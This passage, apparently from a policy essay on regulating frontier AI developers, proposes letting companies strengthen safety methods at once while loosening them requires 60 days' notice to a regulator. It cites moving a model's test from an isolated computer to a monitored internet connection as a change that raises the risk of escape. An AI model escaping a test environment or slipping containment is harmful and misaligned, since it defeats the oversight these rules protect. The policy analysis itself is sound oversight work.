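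Another combination would put the outcome in the law and leave the method to the company plan, which a developer could strengthen immediately but could loosen only after giving the regulator 60 days' notice. This would speed up improvements without making protections as quick to remove. Some changes would be hard to classify. Moving a test from an isolated computer to one with a closely monitored internet connection makes the test more realistic but also makes an escape more likely. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether such a change was an improvement, and a deadline for their answer, so that the notice period didn't delay better methods.
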